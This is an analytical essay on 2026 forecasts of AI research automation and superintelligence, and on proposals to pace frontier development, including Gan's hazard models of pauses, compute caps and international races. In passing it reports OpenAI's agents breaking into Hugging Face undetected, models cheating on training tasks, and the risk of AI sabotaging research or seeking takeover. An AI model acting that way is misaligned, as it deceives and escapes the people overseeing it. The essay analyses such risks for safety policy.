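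In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that people should not have needed METR's report, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their pace for months. He thinks many of the revisions were overdue, but that some people have gone too far in treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He puts the probability of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

### The gap between SAR and TED-AI

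The forecasts for 2027 imply a short gap between SAR and TED-AI. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and TED-AI a 50% chance. Any TED-AI would also be a SAR, so this forecaster thinks TED-AI has about a 70% chance of arriving by then if SAR does. Unless SAR arrives very early in the year, the gap would usually have to be only months.

A LessWrong forum post by ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, gives the group's median for TED-AI as July 2027. That is five months after the filtered model's date for SAR, a shorter gap than any of the windows in the earlier illustration with five doublings, which ranged from eight to 30 months. Subtracting one median from another only roughly estimates the gap, since the two dates may come from different simulations.

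The post's own model gives a much later date for TED-AI, February 2029. It divides research taste into two skills. The first is choosing small experiments whose results will hold in large training runs, which researchers can check by doing the large run. The second is choosing measures that track what people want from a model, which is much harder to check. In the AI Futures Model, overall research taste improves by about three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. ronbodkin keeps that rate for the first skill but assumes only half a standard deviation for the second. With the faster rate for both, the model gives June 2027.

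The 20-month difference comes from an assumption about the kind of judgement that conceptual alignment research needs. The slower rate is a guess, but it fits METR's finding that models designed no useful new evaluations. If the slower rate is right, the extra time helps the plan less than it seems to, because AI would still be poor at the alignment work that is hardest to check. But people would have longer to do that work themselves, with AI running the experiments.

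Halstead's adjustments to the August model also reflect uncertainty about the gap between AC and TED-AI. He set a minimum gap of six months in a quarter of his simulations, because real research may have delays that the model leaves out. In most, he also set a maximum of two, five or ten years, to allow for AI speeding up the design and production of chips. He raised the possibility that poor judgement and misalignment in AI systems could come to limit how useful they are for coding, which would slow capability progress until developers improved them. A company would then have a commercial reason to do some alignment work first, though perhaps only enough to make its AI useful.

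### Christiano's estimates

In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. By superintelligence he means AI that is much better than people at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of controlling. Christiano, who argued in 2018 for a gradual takeoff, now heads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and recently joined OpenAI's board, but he was speaking as a private citizen.

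He thinks the risk of an AI takeover over the next year is closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed. Only the one-in-three figure assumes that nobody slows down, so dividing 10% by one third would not give his estimate of the danger once superintelligence exists.

Christiano expects present alignment methods to keep helping for the next few model generations. These include fixing the ways models cheat on their training tasks and building better graders of their work. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic are betting that AI systems will work out a solution during the intelligence explosion.

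In his view, how long the current methods last depends on how quickly new generations arrive. If each generation takes four months, three take a year. At twice that pace, three take six months, and researchers have half as long to replace the current methods.

### The slower forecasts and each group's record

Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports when experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) expect AI to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

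That milestone is broader than SAR, which concerns only AI research. It differs somewhat from TED-AI, which has to match the very best experts, but in nearly all cognitive work rather than in every occupation. These differences seem too small to explain a 20-year gap. The institute also polled its panel in April and May, before METR's report and the Hugging Face attack.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Things that leaders said would happen in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

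The errors were large on some questions. In 2025 Todd joined LEAP, a panel run by the same institute, and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel expected a lower score, but AI reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and they reached $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI seemed to have solved one the month before, though nobody had formally validated the result yet.

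This record is a good reason to think that the institute's medians are too late. If AI progressed twice as fast as its experts expect, the 24 years they forecast would become 12, which gives 2038. But the same forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic growth by now. A milestone that covers every occupation may also depend more on slow changes in the wider economy than a mathematics benchmark does. Their record gives the most reason to doubt slow forecasts of AI research automation, where success is often easy to score.

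*AI 2027* had one of the best records in Todd's comparison. Todd points out that the scenario described what its authors considered the most likely course of events, which was earlier than their median. It underestimated revenue, giving $38 billion a year for the largest company in September 2026, when Anthropic had about $65 billion. But a comparison over 18 months of rapid AI progress favours anyone who expected it, whether or not their reasoning was sound. The comparison also provides little evidence about the step from SAR to TED-AI, which nobody has yet observed.

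### What the sceptics dispute

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but he later changed his mind about what they imply, as he explains in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026). His strongest point is that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, whereas people who expect later dates mostly doubt the step from there to superintelligence. An AI that is superhuman at AI research may still lack data from other fields that it can get only by working in them. If so, METR's report could justify an earlier date for SAR but barely change the date for TED-AI, which would lengthen the gap between them.

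Tadepalli also doubts that AI labour explains most of Anthropic's acceleration. He notes that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experiment compute relative to trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helps no more than before. That part of the acceleration would continue only while the company could keep adding chips faster than usual.

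Tadepalli tests the claim that AI makes Anthropic's researchers about seven times as fast. With Greenblatt's weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, sevenfold labour raises research output about 2.9 times, as would 11 times as much experiment compute. If the claim is right, Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of its experiment compute to losing its AI models. With Cotra's tenfold estimate, the figure is about 94%. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic's researchers would reject such a trade.

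OpenAI surveyed its own researchers and found that the median researcher would have given up 30% of their team's compute to keep using the best models instead of GPT-5.2, which implies that AI makes labour about 1.3 times as fast. This is evidence that survey answers about speed are inflated. But the estimate understates the total effect of AI, because GPT-5.2 was already useful. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be higher than the survey implies.

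Google's recent progress is another objection. In the autumn, its Gemini 4 models closed much of the gap with OpenAI's and Anthropic's public models, although Google's reported gains from research automation look more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. If a lead in AI research labour were decisive, Tadepalli would expect the leaders to have pulled away. They may still have done so with unreleased models.

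Davidson accepts that METR's findings are strong evidence that AI research will be automated soon, though he updated only moderately towards an intelligence explosion. He argues that anyone who doubts AI's contribution must explain the faster progress in another way, either because the same research effort now yields more progress or because Anthropic added staff or experiment compute. Tadepalli points to experiment compute, and Anthropic could help settle the matter by publishing how much of its compute goes to experiments.

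In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), Ramez Naam disputes the benchmarks. He compares estimates of the length of tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. By his comparison, estimates based on METR's benchmark were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. If the estimated and internal lengths both doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold difference would mean a delay of about 18 months. Naam argues that the internal lengths are also growing much more slowly, which would make the delay longer and is the more serious objection. His growth figures for OpenAI cover only June to October, so the difference in growth rates is still uncertain.

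Some of the disagreement is between probabilities that are not very far apart. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, who has worked on estimates of *r*, gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They agreed that either figure is high enough to require serious planning. But Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, while Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed them both, expects superintelligence by 2030 (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026).

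### The forecasts side by side

These forecasts use different milestones and conditions, and only one pair of dates allows an estimate of the gap between SAR and TED-AI.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date or probability | Months from SAR to TED-AI | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland and colleagues, filtered model | SAR | Median February 2027 | About 5, using the July 2027 TED-AI median that ronbodkin reports | Simulations that match METR's estimate |
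| Lifland and colleagues, overall view | SAR and TED-AI | SAR likely in 2027; TED-AI 35–65% before 2028 | Not given | Several methods and judgement |
| ronbodkin | TED-AI | February 2029 | Not given | Similar model with slower gains in judgement that is hard to check |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Not given | Judgement |
| Tadepalli | TED-AI | Unlikely by the end of 2027 | Not given | Critique of how others read METR's report |
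| Christiano | Superintelligence | About one in three within a year, without a slowdown | Not given | Judgement |
| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 | Not given | Judgement |
| Kokotajlo | AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | Not given | AI Futures Model and judgement |
| Erdil | AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | Not given | Judgement |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 | Not given | Judgement |
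| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI above the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if this century | Not given | Panel survey, April and May 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | Median 2047, if this century | Not given | Panel survey, April and May 2026 |

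## What a deliberate slowdown would add

If AI might go from automating its own research to outclassing human experts in under a year, slowing that transition is an obvious way to get more alignment research done. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for doing so. "Pacing" now usually means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capability. It lengthens the period in which AI systems can still be corrected, but the extra time only helps if researchers learn things that make later models safer and rivals do not use it to catch up.

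### Four options for US law

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* followed the letter by about a week. It lists four rules that a government could impose on AI companies:

| Rule | Example setting | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause | All computing power goes to serving outside customers | Companies could generate training data in advance, and people could still make models cheaper to run |
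| Minimum shares of compute | 70% for customers and 25% for safety research | Auditors must check what the chips are doing |
| Lag on research models | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research | Auditors must tell AI research from other uses |
| Risk cap | Each company may run at most a 1% existential risk per month | Somebody has to estimate the risk, and companies will lobby for low estimates |

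The 25% share comes with the condition that companies publish the safety research it supports. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, since many projects are both. But a company that had to publish its results would gain little by disguising capability research as safety research, because its competitors would get the findings without paying for the chips.

The AI Futures Project thinks the risk cap would be best if a government could run it well. Under a cap, a company benefits from choosing a safer but less efficient design or withdrawing a model that misbehaves, whereas a rule about chips gives it no credit for either. The group admits that 1% a month is an enormous risk. For comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

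By November the group had a more specific plan. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) proposed that companies publish audited figures on how they use their chips, and that a rule cap the share used for capability research. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that time to set up something longer-lasting.

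### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that today's models are worth studying and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability could greatly reduce the risk. He used to think a slowdown made little sense. The models of 2023, he writes, could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone much, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. He changed his mind because of AI's growing part in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face.

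His September plan has three steps. Companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments then try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) added five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The speed limit is a waiting period before a new model may help to build the next one. Parekh's *AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has started with 14 days and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's waiting period could get longer, according to The Straits Times'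 *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

A waiting period is a short version of the lag on research models. If a company produces a new generation every four months, a 14-day wait adds at most about 12% to the cycle, and a 90-day wait at most about 75%. The real delay would be smaller, because the previous model can keep working during the wait.

Amodei still calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The complaint is fair, because the time needed depends on how hard alignment is, and Amodei's confidence that a year or two would be enough assumes that it is not very hard.

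### AI 2040 and Greenblatt's four plans

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a scenario that the group recommends rather than predicts. In this scenario, called Plan A, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035, and restart it in 2040. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and companies train large models only in facilities open to audit. Even with the slowdown, only 8% of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s, according to the podcast summary *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

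The 2035 pause comes at a capability level where people may no longer be able to correct AI reliably. Holding there for five years would be safe only if better monitoring and alignment in the slower years before it had already raised the highest level at which people can still do so.

MIRI's proposal, Plan S, would wait much longer, potentially decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) concedes that the agreement would give up the American lead, could expose sensitive information to inspectors and would hurt industry and financial markets, but argues that racing is worse.

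In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had ranked scenarios by how much time people have for safety work. He also labelled them with letters, but his plans are not the same as the AI Futures Project's:

| Greenblatt's plan | Who slows down | Time for safety work | Closest current proposal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Major powers, under a strong agreement | About ten years | *AI 2040* |
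| B | The US, to protect and use its lead | One to three years | Compute shares or a 15% cap |
| C | The leading company, by spending its own lead | Two to nine months | Anthropic's voluntary delays |
| D | Nobody, though a few staff push for cheap safety measures | Very little | None |

Greenblatt's ranking matters for automated alignment research because the time available determines which kind of research is possible. In a few months, a company can apply remedies that AI agents can already tune. Ten years would let people test whether AI can judge conceptual work and, if it can't, do much of that work themselves.

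### Hazard and safety knowledge in Gan's model

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), by the Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, models a single AI company's progress from the Automated Coder to TED-AI. The company divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research, and its total compute doubles every six months whatever it does.

The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control. *Hazard* is the rate per month at which it happens, if it has not happened already. If the hazard over a period adds up to H, the chance of catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a chance of about 11%, and a 75% chance corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386.

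Gan distinguishes two kinds of danger, as Nick Bostrom did in *Superintelligence* (2014). *State hazard* is the danger of running a model of a given capability, which grows with every month the model is in use. *Step hazard* is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties are still unknown, and it depends on how far capability advances, regardless of speed. A slowdown without any safety research therefore makes things worse, because the company takes the same steps and spends more months running each dangerous model.

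Safety research changes this by building up knowledge, S, which reduces both kinds of danger:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of capability growth) × e^(−S)

In Gan's scenario, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. The company gives half its compute to capability research, 5% to safety and the rest to customers. Progress is slow for a year and then very fast, because by the end AI does research ten times as well and has more chips. The company covers the second half of the capability range in the last three months, which account for three quarters of the total risk.

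A month of safety research at the usual 5% share removes 8.3% of all later hazard, so research helps most if it comes before those three months.

### The minimum learning time

Suppose a regulator wants to promise that hazard will never exceed a cap and that no milestone will arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay would let a rival overtake. Gan sets the cap at 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, and then works out how long the company must spend learning.

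1. Without any safety knowledge, running the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the cap. Knowledge has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times to bring it under.
2. At the usual share, S grows by 0.086 a month. If the company moves all its compute to safety, it has 20 times as much for that purpose but learns only 2.74 times as fast. Gan assumes that half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, and that the other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so the multiplier is 0.5 + 0.5 × √20.
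3. S can then grow by at most 0.236 a month, which halves the hazard every 2.9 months. Doing this 5.8 times takes 17.2 months.

The deadline allows 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay, so the 17.2 months of learning fit. If safety research is less productive than Gan assumes, learning takes proportionally longer. Below 57% of the assumed productivity (17.2/30), it takes more than 30 months, and no policy can keep both promises.

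That calculation is generous, because a company that puts all its compute into safety never advances. Gan also describes a policy that does advance, in which the company spends a year on safety alone and then repeats the full-speed path. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and nearly all the rest can go to safety. This works if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed level, though at 0.69 it leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results don't show whether any policy would work.

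This policy gives customers nothing for 30 months, which loses 13% of the value of five years of service. Gan assumes that the company's compute keeps doubling anyway. A real company without revenue would need investors or a government to pay for that, so a gentler version is more realistic. At the assumed productivity, the policy of this type that loses the least value spends 7.5 months on safety alone and then gives 39% of compute to customers. It loses 4% of that value and also leaves about 8% risk.

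Companies could also take the chips for safety from capability research. According to Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), this is the cheaper source for a company that uses more than 64% of its compute for research. One frontier lab's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers.

### Faster and slower takeoffs

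Gan repeats the analysis for a 36-month takeoff. The AI Futures Project's model gives median takeoffs of nine to 18 months, so the table below also has a nine-month column. That column applies Gan's formulas with the original cap, while his 36-month case uses a slightly tighter cap.

| | 9 months | 18 months | 36 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time available with a 12-month deadline | 21 months | 30 months | 48 months |
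| Minimum learning time | About 15 months | 17.2 months | About 24 months |
| Lowest workable productivity | About 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

The learning time rises with the length of the takeoff because Gan keeps the full-speed risk at 75% for every takeoff length. A company learns more during a longer takeoff, so if its risk is still 75%, the final model must be more dangerous than in the 18-month case.

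A takeoff four times as long lowers the required productivity by less than a third. A regulator who thinks safety research might be only 40% as productive as Gan assumes can't keep both promises in any of these cases. They would have to accept a higher cap or a delay of more than 12 months, which in practice means an agreement with the rival.

### Where the numbers come from

Gan stresses that his inputs are judgements rather than estimates. Five of them come from the AI Futures Project, including the 18 months, the 75% risk and the year of delay. The group offered them as an example and said it was highly uncertain about takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment.

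The 8.3% figure is the weakest, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project guessed that a good risk cap could cut the risk from 75% to about 40%. Gan treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff and works backwards to 8.3%. A 75% risk corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386, and a 40% risk to 0.511. Running the paused model adds 0.018, so twelve months of learning would have to reduce the hazard from 1.386 to 0.493.

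A less optimistic guess changes the answer. If a year's pause would cut the risk only to 60%, then safety research is a little over two fifths as productive as Gan assumes. With the full-speed risk still at 75% and the same cap, the minimum learning time is about 31 months, just over the 30 available. Either guess is reasonable, and no experiment so far shows which is right.

The 0.57 does not depend on the full-speed risk being 75%. Gan cites forecasters who put the risk of a misaligned takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. If the full-speed risk is lower, the cap that uses up the year of delay falls in proportion.

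Gan's baseline also leaves out the plan to automate alignment research. In it, capability research becomes ten times as productive during the takeoff, while a month of safety research removes the same fraction of hazard throughout. This is an extreme form of the asymmetric speed-up that Lermen expects. If AI makes alignment research much faster, the baseline is too pessimistic. It could also be too optimistic, because S includes only knowledge that protects people, and a company could publish a lot of alignment research that is convincing but wrong.

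### What a year of delay buys under each rule

Gan compares the AI Futures Project's rules by setting each one to use a year of delay. He adds a version of the pause in which capability researchers' compute goes to safety research instead of sitting idle or serving customers. The table gives the remaining chance of catastrophe under each rule, compared with 75% at full speed.

| Rule | Safety research as productive as assumed | Half as productive |
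| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum shares of compute | 16% | 40% |
| Pause, with the freed compute going to safety | 20% | 40% |
| Pause, with all compute going to customers | 63% | 67% |
| Risk cap | 65% | 96% |
| Lag on research models | 68% | 81% |

The two pauses are equally long, and almost all the difference between them comes from how the company uses its chips. The AI Futures Project sees its all-customer pause as a stopgap. A year-long pause of this kind would slow AI down but add little safety.

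The risk cap, which the AI Futures Project prefers in principle, does surprisingly badly in Gan's simulation. The company runs at full speed until its hazard reaches the cap, about 13 months in, and then slows down. By then it has a dangerous model, and it spends many more months just under the cap. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months adds up to a 77% chance of catastrophe, so a company can stay under the cap throughout and still probably lose control.

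This is partly due to Gan's simple rule for obeying the cap. A company that learned first could meet the same cap with a total risk of 2%. A government that chose a risk cap would therefore do better to limit both the risk in each month and the total risk over the whole takeoff. The AI Futures Project also expects a cap to encourage safer designs, an effect Gan does not model.

The lag on research models also has benefits beyond those included in the model. It delays the point at which an AI doing the research could sabotage that research or align its successor with its own goals. The public would also get new models before companies used them for research, which would give people more warning of what those models can do.

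### When a pause is worth most

An extra month of safety research reduces all the hazard still ahead, but adds the hazard of running the current model for another month. At the start of Gan's takeoff, nearly all the hazard lies ahead and the current model is fairly harmless, so a month's pause with the usual safety share reduces the total hazard by 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235, or about 0.117. The gain shrinks as the takeoff proceeds, and after month 15.9 a pause does more harm than good.

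The AI Futures Project wants most of the delay to come late in the takeoff, when AI is smarter and can help more with alignment. It criticises fixed shares of compute for slowing the early stages most, but that early slowing is why they do well in Gan's simulation.

So the disagreement is about whether later safety research is more productive, and whether early knowledge still applies to later models. Gan tests both for a 12-month pause with the freed compute going to safety:

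| Safety research at the end of takeoff | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk at the best start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As productive as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as productive | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| As productive as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as productive | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

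Waiting helps only when both conditions hold, and even then it lowers the risk by three percentage points. How much early knowledge carries over matters far more, since losing half of it doubles the risk. If much of what people learn about aligning an Automated Coder fails on a TED-AI, a pause helps much less, no matter when it happens. Researchers could measure this now by testing how well methods developed on one generation of models work on the next.

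According to Gan, other researchers have reached different conclusions about timing. Bostrom, in a 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, considers several phases and concludes that a later pause can be worth more than an earlier one. Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo find that a speed limit that adapts as people learn about a technology's dangers gives the best worst-case guarantee across the possible ways that learning could happen. That favours adjustable pacing over a pause of fixed length.

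Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2026) separate risks that come with time from risks that come with progress, a distinction relevant to what happens after a pause. Compute keeps growing while a company waits, so it can move through later capability levels faster once it resumes. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start therefore lowers the risk by about five points even if safety research achieves nothing, because the company then spends less time with dangerous models.

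That result is hard to believe, since faster progress also leaves people less time to notice that something is wrong. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider the possibility that the danger of an advance rises more than proportionally with its speed, in which case catching up after a pause could add risk. The AI Futures Project similarly worries that if an international agreement collapsed after years of chip production, the unused chips could drive a very fast takeoff. *AI 2040* therefore includes a way for each side to destroy the other's compute.

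### Rivals who do not slow down

The usual objection to slowing down is that a rival will take the lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Much of China's progress comes from using algorithms discovered in the US and from *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If American companies stopped, China would have less and less to copy.

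Gan (2026) calculates in *Agreements Have a Clock* that if a follower is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader who has stopped, about 81% of its initial progress must come from the leader's work. Nobody has measured that share. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so how long America could pause before being caught depends heavily on its advantage in chips.

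Gan then estimates the worldwide chance of catastrophe, counting the follower's models as well as the leader's:

| What the two countries do | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- |
| Both race | 80% |
| The leader pauses for 12 months and the follower races | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% |

A leader that pauses alone does almost as well as if both countries paused for a year, but it can't pause for more than 12 months without losing its lead.

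All four figures assume that the danger ends everywhere when the first country reaches TED-AI, perhaps because its AI can protect everyone. If each country has to get through its own takeoff safely, the 24-month joint pause still leaves a 79% risk, because the follower does less safety research and goes through its full takeoff. A slowdown in the US alone therefore makes sense mainly for people who expect the first aligned AI to defend the world against the others. Some domestic rules, such as a monthly cap or a lag on research models, could raise the worldwide risk. They slow the leader most near the end, which lets the follower catch up when both have very capable AI.

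A pause agreement gets harder to keep as chips accumulate. A country that broke the pause on its first day would need 12 months to catch up, but after two years it would need only 5.7. The other side then has less time to notice and respond, so it has to pay for closer monitoring. In Gan's example, both countries are willing to keep the agreement until month 18.9, or month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. The payoffs are illustrative, but *AI 2040* proposes a five-year pause. For a pause to last that long, inspectors would have to be much cheaper or more effective than Gan assumes, or the two countries would also have to limit the growth of compute.

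Companies face the same problem with each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three racing companies that get through the takeoff in 18 months, while a rule chosen in their joint interest would stretch it to 69 months. Each company gets the whole benefit of going faster but bears only part of the danger. If one slows down alone, its rivals also slow down, but by less. This suggests that Anthropic's 14-day wait will do little by itself, though it may show regulators that such a wait is practical. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September, but it provides for safety audits and sets no limit on speed.

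### Stolen models

The risk of theft weakens the argument for racing. The AI Futures Project says that American companies are far from able to keep a determined government out of their computers. If China can steal a superhuman model soon after an American company trains it, the company's lead lasts only as long as the theft takes. Slowing capability development while improving security could give the US a larger lead at the capability level where a lead matters most.

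A pause also gives thieves more time to steal whatever model the company is holding. It is still worthwhile if companies use the time to improve security, because thieves would get a weaker model than they would have got during a race. OpenAI did not know for about a week that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, so companies have a lot to fix before they face a foreign intelligence service.

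Anton Leicht makes a broader objection to stopping in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026). He thinks halting AI and then resuming in a worse position would be a blunder. He is more open to pacing, in which governments speed up when security is good and slow down when institutions can't cope, but he warns that nobody has settled what pacing means in practice. He worries that policymakers in a hurry might pick a bad version, such as a pause that doesn't use the freed compute for safety.

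### Whether to pause now or wait

Carlsmith sees a case for saving restraint for the sweet spot if people will accept only a limited amount of it. If companies paused earlier, they might be back at full speed when the most useful and most dangerous systems arrive.

The AI Futures Project argues that early pacing sets a precedent and teaches governments and auditors how to do it before mistakes become disastrous. It adds that a plan to wait for the Automated Coder may never be carried out, because a government might change its mind or people might not agree that AI had reached that milestone until it had passed more dangerous ones. In August, the group was sure that aggressive pacing should start at roughly the Automated Coder. Its members disagreed about starting it right away, partly because they expected the milestone at different times, but all wanted to try moderate measures immediately.

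The group's view hardened as evidence of acceleration came in. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls for a pause on AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt at an international deal. If China refused the deal, American companies would resume development as slowly as they could without losing the lead. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead, even with AI doing much of the safety research.

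Mowshowitz reports that Christiano also wants to pause now, until alignment and security are in a much better state. Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to 12 months. Present methods may still work, but he expects them to last only a few more model generations, and a pause that started after they failed would leave people with a model they could not trust to help.

Whether this is persuasive depends on how fast AI would otherwise advance, and Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thinks this question explains much of the disagreement about pacing. Someone who expects the Automated Coder in 2030 can reasonably want to save the effort for later, while someone who expects a SAR within months has little reason to save it.

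Gan's figures give some support to pausing early. In the case most favourable to waiting, a company that pauses at the Automated Coder ends up with a 30% risk instead of the best possible 27%. A company that waits too long reaches the last three months, when most of the danger comes and a pause can do more harm than good. Nobody will know the exact month during a real takeoff, so it is safer to pause too early than too late.

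But Gan measures time from the Automated Coder, a milestone that most forecasters don't think AI has reached. His model doesn't support pausing years beforehand, when more of what people learned might not carry over to later systems. It does suggest that a government should have its auditors in place before AI reaches the milestone, because building the institutions could take up most of the pause.
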